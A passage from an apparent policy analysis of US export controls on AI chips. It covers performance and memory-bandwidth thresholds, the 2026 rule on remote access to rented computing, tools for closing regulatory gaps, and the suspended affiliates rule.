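Because buyers can combine weaker chips, the team should compare cost as well as speed. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of an H20 but only 5.16 times as much per dollar. It has 2.57 times as much TPP per dollar as the H200. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no way to do so.

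Software also changes the estimate after a rule is in force. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware controls, recommends following Chinese laboratories' papers, code and model weights to see how they get more out of chips the rules allow. IFP says the Chinese company Tencent may have used H20s to train the large model Hunyuan-Large. The team should therefore not treat the H20's slow processor as proof that nobody would train on it.

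### Counting harmless products

The 2023 limits covered some products that posed much less risk than the H20. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, has a TPP of about 5,285, above the 4,800 limit. But it has a quarter of the H20's memory and a quarter of its memory bandwidth (about 1,000 gigabytes a second), and it has no fast connection to other GPUs. By the writing formula, it would run a model that fit in its memory at a quarter of the H20's speed.

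BIS reduced this harm with exceptions. The entry does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. Such a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more may qualify for a license exception. These exceptions help gamers, but they make a chip's treatment depend partly on how its maker markets it.

A TPP threshold can also cover chips built for science. A chip reaches 4,800 by doing 75 trillion 64-bit operations a second, even if it is poor at the shorter arithmetic that AI uses. The rule is working as intended if it is meant to restrict nuclear weapons simulations. If it is meant only to restrict AI, it wrongly covers harmless products such as a climate researcher's chip.

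The count should include sales that companies give up out of caution. One comment on the 2022 rule warned that smaller companies might "over-comply" by refusing lawful business, and another estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of items. BIS rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations in 3A090 anyway. A team could estimate the effect of this caution by giving a draft rule and 20 data sheets to several export compliance officers and counting how many harmless chips they would refuse to ship.

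### Whether older factories can make competitive chips

The lowest limit worth setting depends on which chips China can make itself. Governments often assume that older manufacturing processes produce much weaker AI chips. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, challenges this assumption by examining whether a 12-nanometer chip could match Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometer processes.

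The study divides an AI program's running time into work limited by processing speed, by memory bandwidth and by latency, which is time spent waiting for small operations to finish. It then estimates how much faster the same design would run if a factory made it with newer transistors:

speedup = 1 ÷ (processing share ÷ processing speedup + memory share ÷ memory speedup + latency share ÷ latency speedup)

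Moving from 12 to 3 nanometers fits 6.7 times as many transistors into the same area and lets them run about 2.2 times as fast, so processing speeds up 14.5 times. Memory doesn't speed up, because a manufacturer can attach the same HBM to either chip. For a language model, the study assigns 64 percent of the time to processing and 10 percent to latency, which leaves 26 percent for memory. If latency improves by the square root of the increase in transistors, or about 2.6 times, the whole program runs 2.9 times as fast, compared with the eight times that a traditional reading of Moore's Law would predict.

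The formula did fairly well when the study used it to predict how much faster the A100 would be than the older V100. For the language model BERT, it predicted a speedup of 2.3 times, and the measured speedup was 2.1. It did worse on a recommendation system, where it predicted 1.8 and the measured speedup was 1.2.

A better design could make up the remaining difference. The study describes Galileo, a 12-nanometer design built from many small processing tiles. It leaves out hardware that AI doesn't need, such as large numbers of 64-bit arithmetic units, and its tiles send data to one another without waiting for requests. According to the study, specialized designs of this kind can outperform the A100 and H100.

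Galileo exists only as a model, and the study looks at single machines rather than large clusters. Its result also depends on the 12-nanometer chip having memory as fast as its rivals'. Since December 2024, BIS has restricted separately sold HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, and Chinese companies have been short of advanced memory. The older transistors also use more than twice as much power. The study is therefore better evidence that memory controls matter than that China can already match Nvidia with old factories. It is also a reason not to judge a chip's capability by its manufacturing process alone.

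### Comparing possible measures

The table compares the current measure with four alternatives. The ratings are judgments.

| Measure | Ease of verification | Resistance to design-arounds | Harm to gaming and scientific chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP and performance density | High, from specifications and die area | Low for running models, better for training | Moderate, with exceptions for gaming |
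| Memory bandwidth | High, from specifications or a laboratory test | Good against chips like the H20, poor against chips that keep data on the processor | Low for gaming, high for science |
| Measured benchmarks | Moderate, because testers need the chip and suitable software | Good if the tests change, poor if they are fixed | Low if the tests match the purpose |
| Limits on architecture | Moderate, from design documents and inspection of the die | Good until AI models change | Very low for gaming, uncertain for science |
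| General capability test | Low, because officials must judge each chip | High in principle | Unpredictable |

In 2025, IFP proposed two ways to control memory. BIS could restrict any data center chip packaged with HBM that would need a license if sold separately, or it could add a limit on memory bandwidth. The existing HBM control excludes memory packaged with a processor, so between December 2024 and April 2025 Nvidia could ship HBM inside an H20 without the license that the same memory would have needed if sold separately. The packaging rule would reuse an existing definition and spare gaming cards, which generally use a different kind of memory. The bandwidth limit would be easier to adjust. Either rule would also affect scientific chips, which often use HBM.

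Benchmarks come closest to the purpose of the rule because they measure how well a chip does AI work. MLPerf, a widely used set of tests, already covers language, images, speech and recommendations, and the laboratories that check H200 shipments could run similar tests. The main danger, similar to the Volkswagen case, is that an exporter who wants a low score could supply software that runs the tests slowly, then improve it after the sale. Testers would have to use their own software and keep some of the tests secret.

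Ning and Wentzlaff favor limits on chip architecture. They argue that regulators could stop relying on how a chip is marketed and instead specify features that suit it to games but inherently limit its AI performance. A buyer would find it hard to reverse a limit built into the silicon. The weakness of such a rule is that it depends on how today's models work.

A general capability test would apply the idea of the drug analogue law to chips by requiring a license for any chip that does the stated workload about as well as a named chip. This would create uncertainty for exporters, so the test is better suited to a red team's assessments than to the text of a rule.

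The best combination is probably a rule based on TPP and memory bandwidth, with annual benchmarks to check that it still separates strong chips from weak ones. To illustrate the last step of the procedure, suppose a chip needed a license if it had a TPP of at least 1,600 and memory bandwidth of at least 2,000 gigabytes a second. This rule would cover all six chips in the earlier table and release the RTX 4090 from control. But requiring both conditions would repeat the mistake of 2022, because a chip with an H100's processor and memory below the bandwidth threshold would need no license and could still read prompts quickly.

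The team might then add a limit that covers any chip with a TPP of 7,000 or more, regardless of its memory. Nvidia's newer RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700 and a memory bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so it would fall just below both limits. A slightly faster successor would reach or exceed at least one of them, and officials would have to review the numbers before it went on sale.

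## Testing a rule on rented computing power

A chip threshold restricts only buyers who need to import the chips. A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, restricts such rentals. The rule suits a full review because its effect depends on how companies and officials interpret a few words, and because the bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

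### How the control works

The license requirement attaches to the chips, and the data center's customers determine whether it applies. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if all of these conditions hold:

- The data center receiving the chips will supply computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a covered customer.
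- The customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.
- The volume of computing power is "significant."
- The exporter has "knowledge" of all this.

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' processing-speed scores. Operators must add up the computing power at "linked" data centers, which pool resources, share work and copy data among themselves so that they operate as one. A server built abroad isn't exempt from the rule just because American chips make up a small part of its value.

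The owner or operator of a data center also needs a license if the center starts supplying a significant volume to covered customers after export, even if they had no part in the original sale. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. US-headquartered companies are exempt from this part if they meet a reporting requirement, which is monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption doesn't cover the remote-access control, so an American cloud company in Singapore still has to check who its customers are.

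### Four years of lawful rental

The gap began with how BIS interpreted its regulations. In January 2009 the bureau issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore still rent chips outside China after the first chip rule restricted shipments of the same chips to China in October 2022. A red team could have found this gap without an engineer, because the opinion was in BIS's files.

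The lag from October 7, 2022 to November 19, 2026 is just over 49 months, longer than in any of the four episodes measured earlier. Little of this lag came from policymakers being slow to notice the problem. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) (Tang and Tran, 2026), notes that similar proposals had circulated in earlier years. In January 2026 BIS required Chinese buyers of H200s to agree to screen their remote users.

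The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 might have narrowed the gap, because it would have required licenses for advanced chips in most of the world, including places where Chinese companies rent them. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The remote-access rule, which formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, came 18 months later.

BIS could have acted without waiting for Lawler's bill. The new rule relies on BIS's existing power to control how buyers use exported chips, and IST's working group had called using that power for overseas data centers "quite doable" nine months earlier. Relations with China may have contributed to the delay. The week before the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected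 of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a serious dispute with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump was speaking about one company, but the same worry would apply to a broader rule.

The House has passed the bill, and in June 2026 Lawler also offered its text as a House amendment to the annual defense bill. The proposal would still matter because the new rule covers foreign data centers. Selling a chip to a data center in Virginia is not an export, so a Chinese company could apparently rent thousands of B300s there without triggering the new control. A red team should report this gap first, since the United States has so many of the world's advanced chips.

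Regulators have some reasons to leave this gap open for now. Cloud providers already meter their customers' use for billing and can cut off access, and American authorities can reach a provider in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia. Tang and Tran add that restricting foreigners' use of chips inside the United States raises distinct legal questions. But a provider that isn't required to check who owns its customers may not know which ones to cut off.

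### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so at most 757 of them stay within the limit. The table shows the largest number of each chip that stays within the limit and their combined memory bandwidth. The last row assumes that TPP grows from the B300's level by 69 percent a year, the growth rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the 16-bit speed of each year's best chip.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Combined memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
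|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 4,900 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2,536 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 3,634 |
| B300 | About 56,000 | About 214 | About 1,710 |
| Hypothetical best chip of 2028 | About 270,000 | About 44 | Unknown |

Newer chips reach the limit with the same combined processing speed, but fewer are needed and they cost less in total. A B300 provides 2.57 times as much TPP per dollar as an H200, so 12 million TPP of B300s costs about 61 percent less than the same amount of H200s. As chips improve, more ordinary companies will be able to afford enough computing to exceed the limit.

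Meanwhile, developers will be able to do more within the limit as training becomes more efficient. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had 2.7 times the permitted TPP, but a company could stay within the limit with 757 H100s and do the same amount of computing as V3's training in under five and a half months. So a fixed limit can become too strict for ordinary businesses and too loose for AI labs at the same time, and raising or lowering it would fix one problem but worsen the other.

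The limit restricts how fast a customer can compute but not for how long. BIS could instead limit total computing, measured as TPP multiplied by the hours rented. But a small company that rented 171 H100s for two years would use about as much computing as DeepSeek did for V3, so this limit would eventually restrict harmless customers who rent a modest number of chips for a long time.

The rule's introduction mentions both training and running advanced models, but TPP is a poor guide to how fast a data center generates text. A group of A100s at the limit has almost three times the memory bandwidth of a group of B300s at the limit, although the A100s would take up more space and use more electricity. The rule also covers only chips on the existing control list, which leaves out the H20, so a data center could apparently supply any number of H20s without a license under the remote-access control.

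It is hard to say whether 12 million is the right number. BIS used a much higher one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which had an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. Wiley's earlier alert, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, describes this as a low amount that posed no significant national security risk. But that exception excluded buyers headquartered in China, so both numbers can be reasonable.

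### Eight hypothetical customers

The cases below test the rule's main definitions, on the assumption that the rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training or running advanced AI models at scale. In each case, the data centers are in Japan, where the separate requirement for five countries doesn't apply.

| Term | Hypothetical case | License needed? | Does that serve the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
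| Significant | A Chinese lab rents 700 H100s for a year to train a language model | No | No |
| Significant | A Chinese animation studio rents 230 B300s to make a film | Yes | No |
| Linked | A Chinese lab runs one training job on 400 H100s at each of two sites that operate as one | Yes | Yes |
| Linked | An operator rents 400 H100s at each of two sites to unrelated Chinese banks, and the sites share only a backup system | Unclear | Not if the answer is yes |
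| Headquartered | A lab with no parent company moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore but keeps its researchers in Beijing | Probably not | No |
| Headquartered | A German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s to test braking software | Probably | No |
| Knowledge | An operator rents 5,000 H100s to a reseller that won't name its customers, who are Chinese labs | Probably | Yes |
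| Knowledge | A Chinese company secretly buys a London startup that rents 900 H100s | Not until the operator learns of it | Depends on the startup's work |

The rule's introduction doesn't make clear whether "significant" computing power is measured for each customer or for all covered customers together, because it refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies." Suppose ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s at the same data center. None of them would come near a limit applied to each customer, but together they would exceed a combined limit by about a third. The law firms' summaries differ in the same way, with Wiley referring to one entity and Morrison Foerster to companies. BIS should state which reading it intends, because an operator might otherwise turn away a startup that the rule allows it to serve.

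The difficulty with "linked" is deciding how much the sites must share. Nearly all large cloud companies connect their data centers, and many copy data between them to guard against failures. If any connection were enough, a company's whole network might count as one site. If sites had to pool resources, distribute work and copy data, a pair that did only two of these might not count. Nvidia could sell the H800 under the 2022 rule because that rule, too, covered only chips that met all of its conditions. On the day the rule on rented computing took effect, Morrison Foerster suggested that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they sell to covered customers. That may be sensible compliance, but it also means some operators will design their networks to fall outside the definition.

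The headquarters test covers ordinary subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are. It is weaker when a company moves its headquarters, or when Chinese investors influence a company without being its parent. According to the rule's summary, data centers and exporters should check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in covered countries, which is broader than the test for a license. An operator that found a 20 percent Chinese shareholder might not know what to do about it. BIS could resolve this by explaining which kinds of control make a company count as Chinese.

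The test also covers some harmless foreign businesses. The German carmaker's subsidiary has its own headquarters in Shanghai, so it appears to need a license even though its parent is German. The license requirement would at least give officials a chance to see what the subsidiary was doing. They could exempt subsidiaries of companies from allied countries to handle routine cases, though some of those subsidiaries do sensitive work in China.

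Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An operator therefore can't protect itself by refusing to ask about a reseller's customers, and is in a better position if it asks and is told a convincing lie. Lawler's bill defines remote access to include access on a "reckless, or negligent basis." That would make it easier to act against careless operators, but could also expose honest ones to penalties for failing to detect a skilled deception.

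Two more cases involve the kind of work that customers do. In the first, a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s for an exempt recommender system and trains a language model on them at night, when few people are shopping. The chips are the same, so only the operator's records of what ran on them could reveal the change. In the second, a Chinese company buys answers from an American company's finished AI model through an overseas data center. The data center is arguably computing "for" the Chinese company, but its operator may not know how much capacity each customer uses. BIS should specify whether buying answers counts as access to computing power.

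BIS announced that the rule would bring protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, but it would still review the two kinds of license application differently. The rule's introduction provides for case-by-case review of all applications under the new control, while applications to ship B300s to China still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company may have a better chance of getting permission to rent B300s in Japan than to import them. BIS can still refuse a rental application, and a rented chip is easier to take back than an exported one. If the difference is deliberate, BIS should explain it in the rule.

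### Splitting work and lowering the limit

Several members of IST's working group pointed out that customers might split a job among separate clusters, each below the limit. If a sensitive job could run on roughly ten clusters, they said, the threshold might have to be a tenth of the size of the job it was meant to catch. A tenth of the new rule's limit would be 1.2 million TPP, enough for 75 H100s or only 21 B300s.

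Tang and Tran published this estimate, which was about cloud thresholds in general, before the rule came out. It is an opinion from a discussion, not a measurement, and the right factor depends on the job. Training slows down when the connections between clusters are slow, but running a finished model is much easier to divide because each user's conversation can go to a different cluster. A red team could measure the loss for a few typical jobs and recommend a factor for each. The rule already addresses part of the problem by adding up linked data centers, but that depends on how an operator connects its buildings, and a customer could still rent from unrelated operators.

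A lower limit would mostly burden people who are not trying to evade the rule. To find one customer behind many small accounts, cloud companies would have to compare details such as payments, identities and the timing of use, sometimes across several intermediaries. Tang and Tran warn that this would subject university researchers, startups and ordinary businesses to more logging and identity checks. Providers would need rules on how long to keep the data and who could see it. A small operator that now has no Chinese customers near the limit might also have to investigate the ownership of dozens of Chinese customers.

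Other members of the working group thought these costs were manageable, because typical research and commercial jobs use orders of magnitude less computing power than training a leading model. That argument was fair for a high limit, but it is weaker for a limit of 21 of today's fastest chips and would weaken further each year as chips improved.

BIS could separate reporting from licensing. It might keep the license limit at 12 million TPP and require cloud companies to report covered customers above 1.2 million, so that officials could add up what one customer rented from different companies. Customers' business would still be exposed to the government, but most of them would not have to apply for a license. The working group also discussed stricter rules for the most advanced chips and looser ones for older hardware. That would reduce the burden on routine work, although the A100 figures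 above suggest that older chips can matter a lot for running models.

Any tighter rule may also move demand elsewhere. Tang and Tran expect that customers who lose cloud access could try to buy chips, including smuggled ones, or turn to providers outside the United States. Operators could also fill their data centers with Huawei chips instead of American ones.

### Ninety days for existing services

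Some data centers were already supplying more than the limit to covered customers when the rule came out. They have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions."

Operators must receive a license by the deadline, not just apply for one. Licenses for chip exports to allied countries took an average of 76 days in early 2025. At that pace, an operator would have had to apply by December 3, two weeks after the rule took effect, to get an answer in time. Officials can lawfully take up to 90 days, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline. The comment period ends only 29 days before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to correct the definitions before operators must rely on them. A simple fix would be to let operators continue while BIS considers applications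 filed on time, but this would also prolong the access that the rule is meant to restrict.

The threatened penalty gives operators that plan to buy more American chips a strong reason to comply, since they could lose their supply. Operators that already have all the chips they need have less to lose, though Commerce can add companies to its list of restricted parties. A red team should ask how many existing services fall into each group. Morrison Foerster also describes the rule's statements about the legality of past deployments as "significant but contestable," so some operators may dispute that they did anything that needed a license.

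### Authorship and reactions

BIS said the rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, and "at the direction of" both. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Yet the rule lists BIS officials as the contacts for general and technical questions, and the bureau has to interpret the text and decide on applications. If its engineers saw the draft late, or saw only part of it, they may now be finding problems they could have pointed out earlier. No public account describes how much they contributed.

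Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that BIS issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. Johnson also wrote that the rule restricts exports to data centers in countries under arms embargoes, but the restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered. A specialist reporter's mistake on the first day suggests that small operators without export lawyers may misread the rule too.

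Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule and said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years," according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Singapore's ministries responded more cautiously, saying they did not condone companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls and were asking affected businesses about the impact, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

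China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Officials have reason to take the warning seriously, given China's response to the 2025 rule on subsidiaries, which the US government soon suspended. The team can't predict from a review of the definitions whether China will retaliate, so it should get that assessment from the State Department and the intelligence agencies before recommending a lower limit.

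## Choosing a repair and bringing it into force

Suppose the team learns that an American startup plans to sell China a data center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,300, a performance density of 2.8 and memory bandwidth of 5,000 gigabytes a second. Judged by bandwidth alone, the chip would generate text about 50 percent faster than an H100, yet it falls outside the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 or any chip with equal bandwidth. Nvidia would therefore need a license for this chip, but the startup would not, because the notice applies only to Nvidia. This gap appears to exist today, since the control list still has no limit on memory bandwidth.

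BIS has several tools for closing a gap like this one. The times in the table are rough estimates from the US record.

| Tool | Time needed | Legal basis | Who must comply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Days to weeks | The existing rule | Everyone the existing rule covers | Cannot add a new limit |
| Is-informed letter | A few days | End-use sections of the regulations | Companies that receive it | Private, so competitors may keep selling |
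| Interim final rule | Two months to a year | Export Control Reform Act | Everyone | Mistakes take effect before outsiders see them |
| Ordinary rule with prior comment | Probably a year or more | The same Act, which allows prior comment but doesn't require it | Everyone, after the comment period | Tells buyers what to stockpile |
| Statute | Often years | Congress's own powers | Everyone, including BIS | Hard to update |

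### Guidance and letters

Guidance can only explain what a rule already requires. BIS's regulations require a license for many chips below the performance limits if the exporter knows they are going into a supercomputer in China. BIS could publish examples of data centers that count as supercomputers, which might stop the startup's largest sales but not its smaller ones.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that companies need a license to sell advanced AI chips to any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months, and that Trump administration officials disputed this. If the officials were wrong, the guidance was a weak repair, because guidance cannot create a requirement that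 the regulations lack.

BIS uses an is-informed letter to tell a named company that a particular export now needs a license. Under BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must give or direct the notice. Officials can give it orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. They must find an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a use listed in the section. The government told Nvidia that the license requirement for its H20 chip addressed possible use in a Chinese supercomputer, although the chip's main strength was generating text. A red team that recommends a letter must therefore connect its finding to a listed use.

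BIS sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD shortly before the first chip rule, under a different section of the regulations (McPherson, 2022). The law firm Miller & Chevalier says BIS has used these letters more often in recent years. A letter could stop the startup's first shipment. But a competitor without a letter could lawfully sell a similar chip, and outsiders can't check a private letter for mistakes. The H20 notice has served in place of a published rule for 20 months.

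Congress is considering a time limit on these letters. According to the Office of Senator Kevin Cramer, a Senate bill would end any letter within 60 days unless BIS published the restriction, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1. But H.R. 8284, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2026, and an amendment offered in the U.S. House of Representatives in June both start the 60 days when officials issue a license under the letter. If officials refused every application, the 60 days would apparently never start, and the most restrictive letters could last indefinitely. Congress could fix this by counting from the date of the letter.

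For the startup's chip, BIS should send letters to every company likely to sell something similar and start drafting an interim final rule the same day. The letters would prevent early sales while officials wrote a limit that applied to everyone.

### Why BIS can skip prior comment

Most US agencies have to publish a draft rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect, and companies can ask a court to strike down a rule as arbitrary. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts most export control decisions from the general laws that provide for both. Before amending the regulations, the President must notify two congressional committees and explain why, but the section sets no minimum notice period.

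The Export Administration Act of 1979 contained the same exemption, but Congress also stated in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* that it intended officials to propose new controls for comment first where practicable. If a control took effect immediately, officials were to consider comments fully and then reissue it in final form. The 2018 section has no such statement of intent.

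The main argument for skipping prior comment is that buyers would use the comment period to stock up before the rule took effect. At the rate Nvidia was selling A800s and H800s in the third quarter of 2023, a 60-day comment period would have allowed about 56,000 more sales, even if no one had bought early. Officials would then have needed more time to read the comments.

When BIS issues an interim final rule, companies lose the chance to suggest corrections before it binds them. Some told GAO that they had stopped exporting until they understood the new requirements. Others had thousands of suppliers, each with its own interpretation of the requirements. Company representatives asked BIS to return to proposing rules first, but officials said they might continue to use interim final rules.

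Comments submitted afterward are a poor substitute if BIS doesn't answer them promptly. BIS answered comments on the 2022 rule when it revised the rule a year later, but in October 2024 it was still reviewing some comments on the 2023 rules. A deadline for answering, perhaps 90 days after comments close, would reduce the harm to companies without giving buyers any warning.

The *Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act*, a bill introduced in April 2026, would instead require more outreach to companies before major rules, according to congress.wiki. Broad outreach would make leaks more likely. A red team could provide some of the same scrutiny by asking a few engineers narrow technical questions without showing them the draft.

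### Rules built to change

Officials can also write a rule so that it needs fewer emergency repairs. The simplest way is to set an annual deadline for BIS to either change a limit or publish its reason for keeping it. Companies can then plan around one date, and officials can't leave an outdated limit in place by doing nothing.

A technical annex puts all the numbers in one place, separate from the definitions. This would save the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) little time, because it can already amend the control list without prior comment. But companies would know where to look, and officials would be less likely to overlook an old number, as they did with the 500 MTOPS figure in the computer rules. BIS used a similar shortcut for countries in its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which lets the Commerce Secretary add to the five listed countries after consulting the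 Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor.

An indexed threshold changes automatically according to a formula. Suppose a rule covers every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and officials want the threshold to rise with ordinary progress in chips. Epoch AI found that 16-bit processing speed grew by 36 percent a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62 percent in a narrower group of chips. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical.

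| TPP | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rising 36 percent a year | 4,800 | 6,528 | 8,878 | 12,074 |
| Limit rising 62 percent a year | 4,800 | 7,776 | 12,597 | 20,407 |
| Popular gaming card | 3,500 | 6,000 | 9,500 | 14,000 |
| Best chip China makes in quantity | 4,500 | 5,500 | 6,500 | 8,000 |

At 36 percent, the limit becomes too low for harmless products, and exporters need a license for the gaming card from the second year. At 62 percent, it becomes so high that by the third year companies could freely sell China chips with two and a half times the TPP of China's own best product. The H100 and H200, which have a TPP of 15,832, would no longer need a license. Whether China could buy H100s freely would therefore depend on which of two respectable studies regulators used.

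Another problem in the third year is that the gaming card's TPP is higher than that of China's best chip, so any limit that releases the card also releases data center chips better than China's own. No growth rate can solve this. Officials would need a second measure, such as memory bandwidth, and they would not learn that from a formula for TPP.

An index is safer if it prompts a review than if it changes the limit automatically. Each January, the formula could produce a proposed limit, and the team would check it against chips on sale before officials adopted it. Officials should have to approve any increase, because they can't recall chips once companies have exported them.

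Expiry dates force officials to review a measure, but they can also end it by default. A temporary drug ban, for example, lapses if the government does nothing. If a chip limit worked the same way, buyers could wait for it to end, and an agency that missed the date could reopen a gap by accident. Expiry dates suit letters and temporary exemptions better. In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS (2023) gave only one provision an end date, January 1, 2026.

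BIS could also ask companies for advance notice of chips just outside a limit. Its existing 25-day notification procedure applies to certain chips already on the control list, so it would not cover the startup's chip. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a rebuilding.tech proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress (IFP), says that notifying BIS of every shipment has been cumbersome for officials and industry. One notice per chip model would be easier.

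The notice requirement should cover a fairly wide band. The H20's TPP was 1.3 percent below the 2023 threshold, but the H800's data transfer rate was 12 percent below the 2022 threshold. A 10 percent band would have missed the H800, while a 15 percent band would have caught both. Some chips that keep a model's data on the processor could be far from every limit and still generate text quickly, so companies should also have to notify BIS if a chip passes a stated performance test.

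BIS could apply a limited version of a general capability rule by requiring the maker of a notified chip to show that the chip doesn't perform the restricted work as well as an H100. Only companies with chips near a limit would face the uncertainty of an official judgment. Burga proposes a related approach to smuggling, in which BIS would set a security goal and let each company prove that its chip meets it. Chips that could report their approximate location would qualify for easier treatment 60 days after the rule came out, and chips that could restrict their own misuse would qualify after ten months. He argues that BIS then wouldn't have to specify technology that doesn't exist yet. But BIS has few engineers, and it would still have to judge technical evidence.

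### Testing how others will respond

A repair can close the gap in a rule's text and still fail because of how buyers, suppliers or foreign governments respond. The red team should test for this while BIS can still change the draft.

To gauge the risk of early buying, the team should count the days between the first public sign of a rule and its effective date, then estimate how many chips sellers could deliver in that time. BIS announced the remote-access rule on November 15, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also gave some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive. An exemption like this should cover only goods that left before the announcement, or sellers will ship as much as they can before the rule takes effect. Even then, a leak can let buyers stock up before the announcement, as happened with high-bandwidth memory.

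To test whether buyers would move to foreign suppliers, the team can identify the best substitute a buyer could get within a year and check whether the rule covers it. Companies told GAO that some foreign customers had already replaced American parts. The risk depends on the product. Makers of chip manufacturing equipment compete with foreign companies that may face looser rules, whereas many leading chip designers are American. GAO did not measure how much business had moved, so the team should ask for order records before accepting a company's estimate.

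Retaliation is harder to test, because a foreign government can respond in an unrelated market.

### The affiliates rule

The Entity List names foreign companies that face extra license requirements. Until September 2025, it did not cover a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary to buy goods for it, and BIS would have to find that subsidiary and issue another rule to list it.

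The new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). The Treasury had long used the same test for financial sanctions, so many exporters already had ways to apply it. A listed company could try to avoid the rule by reducing its stake to 49 percent. To discourage this, BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign, and it asked for comments on a lower threshold.

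BIS left almost no time for buying before the rule took effect on September 29, the day the text appeared for public inspection and a day before its formal publication. A temporary license allowed certain dealings with affected subsidiaries until November 28.

The rule was hard to comply with, as BIS partly acknowledged. Exporters could no longer rely on a government list of names, because the list would not include every subsidiary. They had to find out who owned each customer, even where ownership records were poor, and could face penalties for an honest mistake. According to the disputed account that Transport Topics reprinted, career staff raised this difficulty with Under Secretary Kessler.

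China cited the rule when it restricted rare earth magnet exports days later. A one-year truce followed, and BIS suspended the rule from November 10, after 42 days in force. The rule may not have been the main cause of China's restrictions. Such broad restrictions would be hard to design in a few days, so China had probably prepared them earlier and used the rule as an occasion to announce them.

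Staff reportedly warned about implementing the rule, not about retaliation. Even if they gave that warning and Kessler had acted on it, a simpler rule might have provoked the same retaliation.

Standard cost estimates would not have revealed the danger either. In the Federal Register (2025) notice of the suspension, BIS estimated that pausing the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer license applications, less than 1 percent of the nearly 38,000 it processed in fiscal 2023. The estimate leaves out the cost of checking ownership, sales that cautious companies abandon, and any foreign response.

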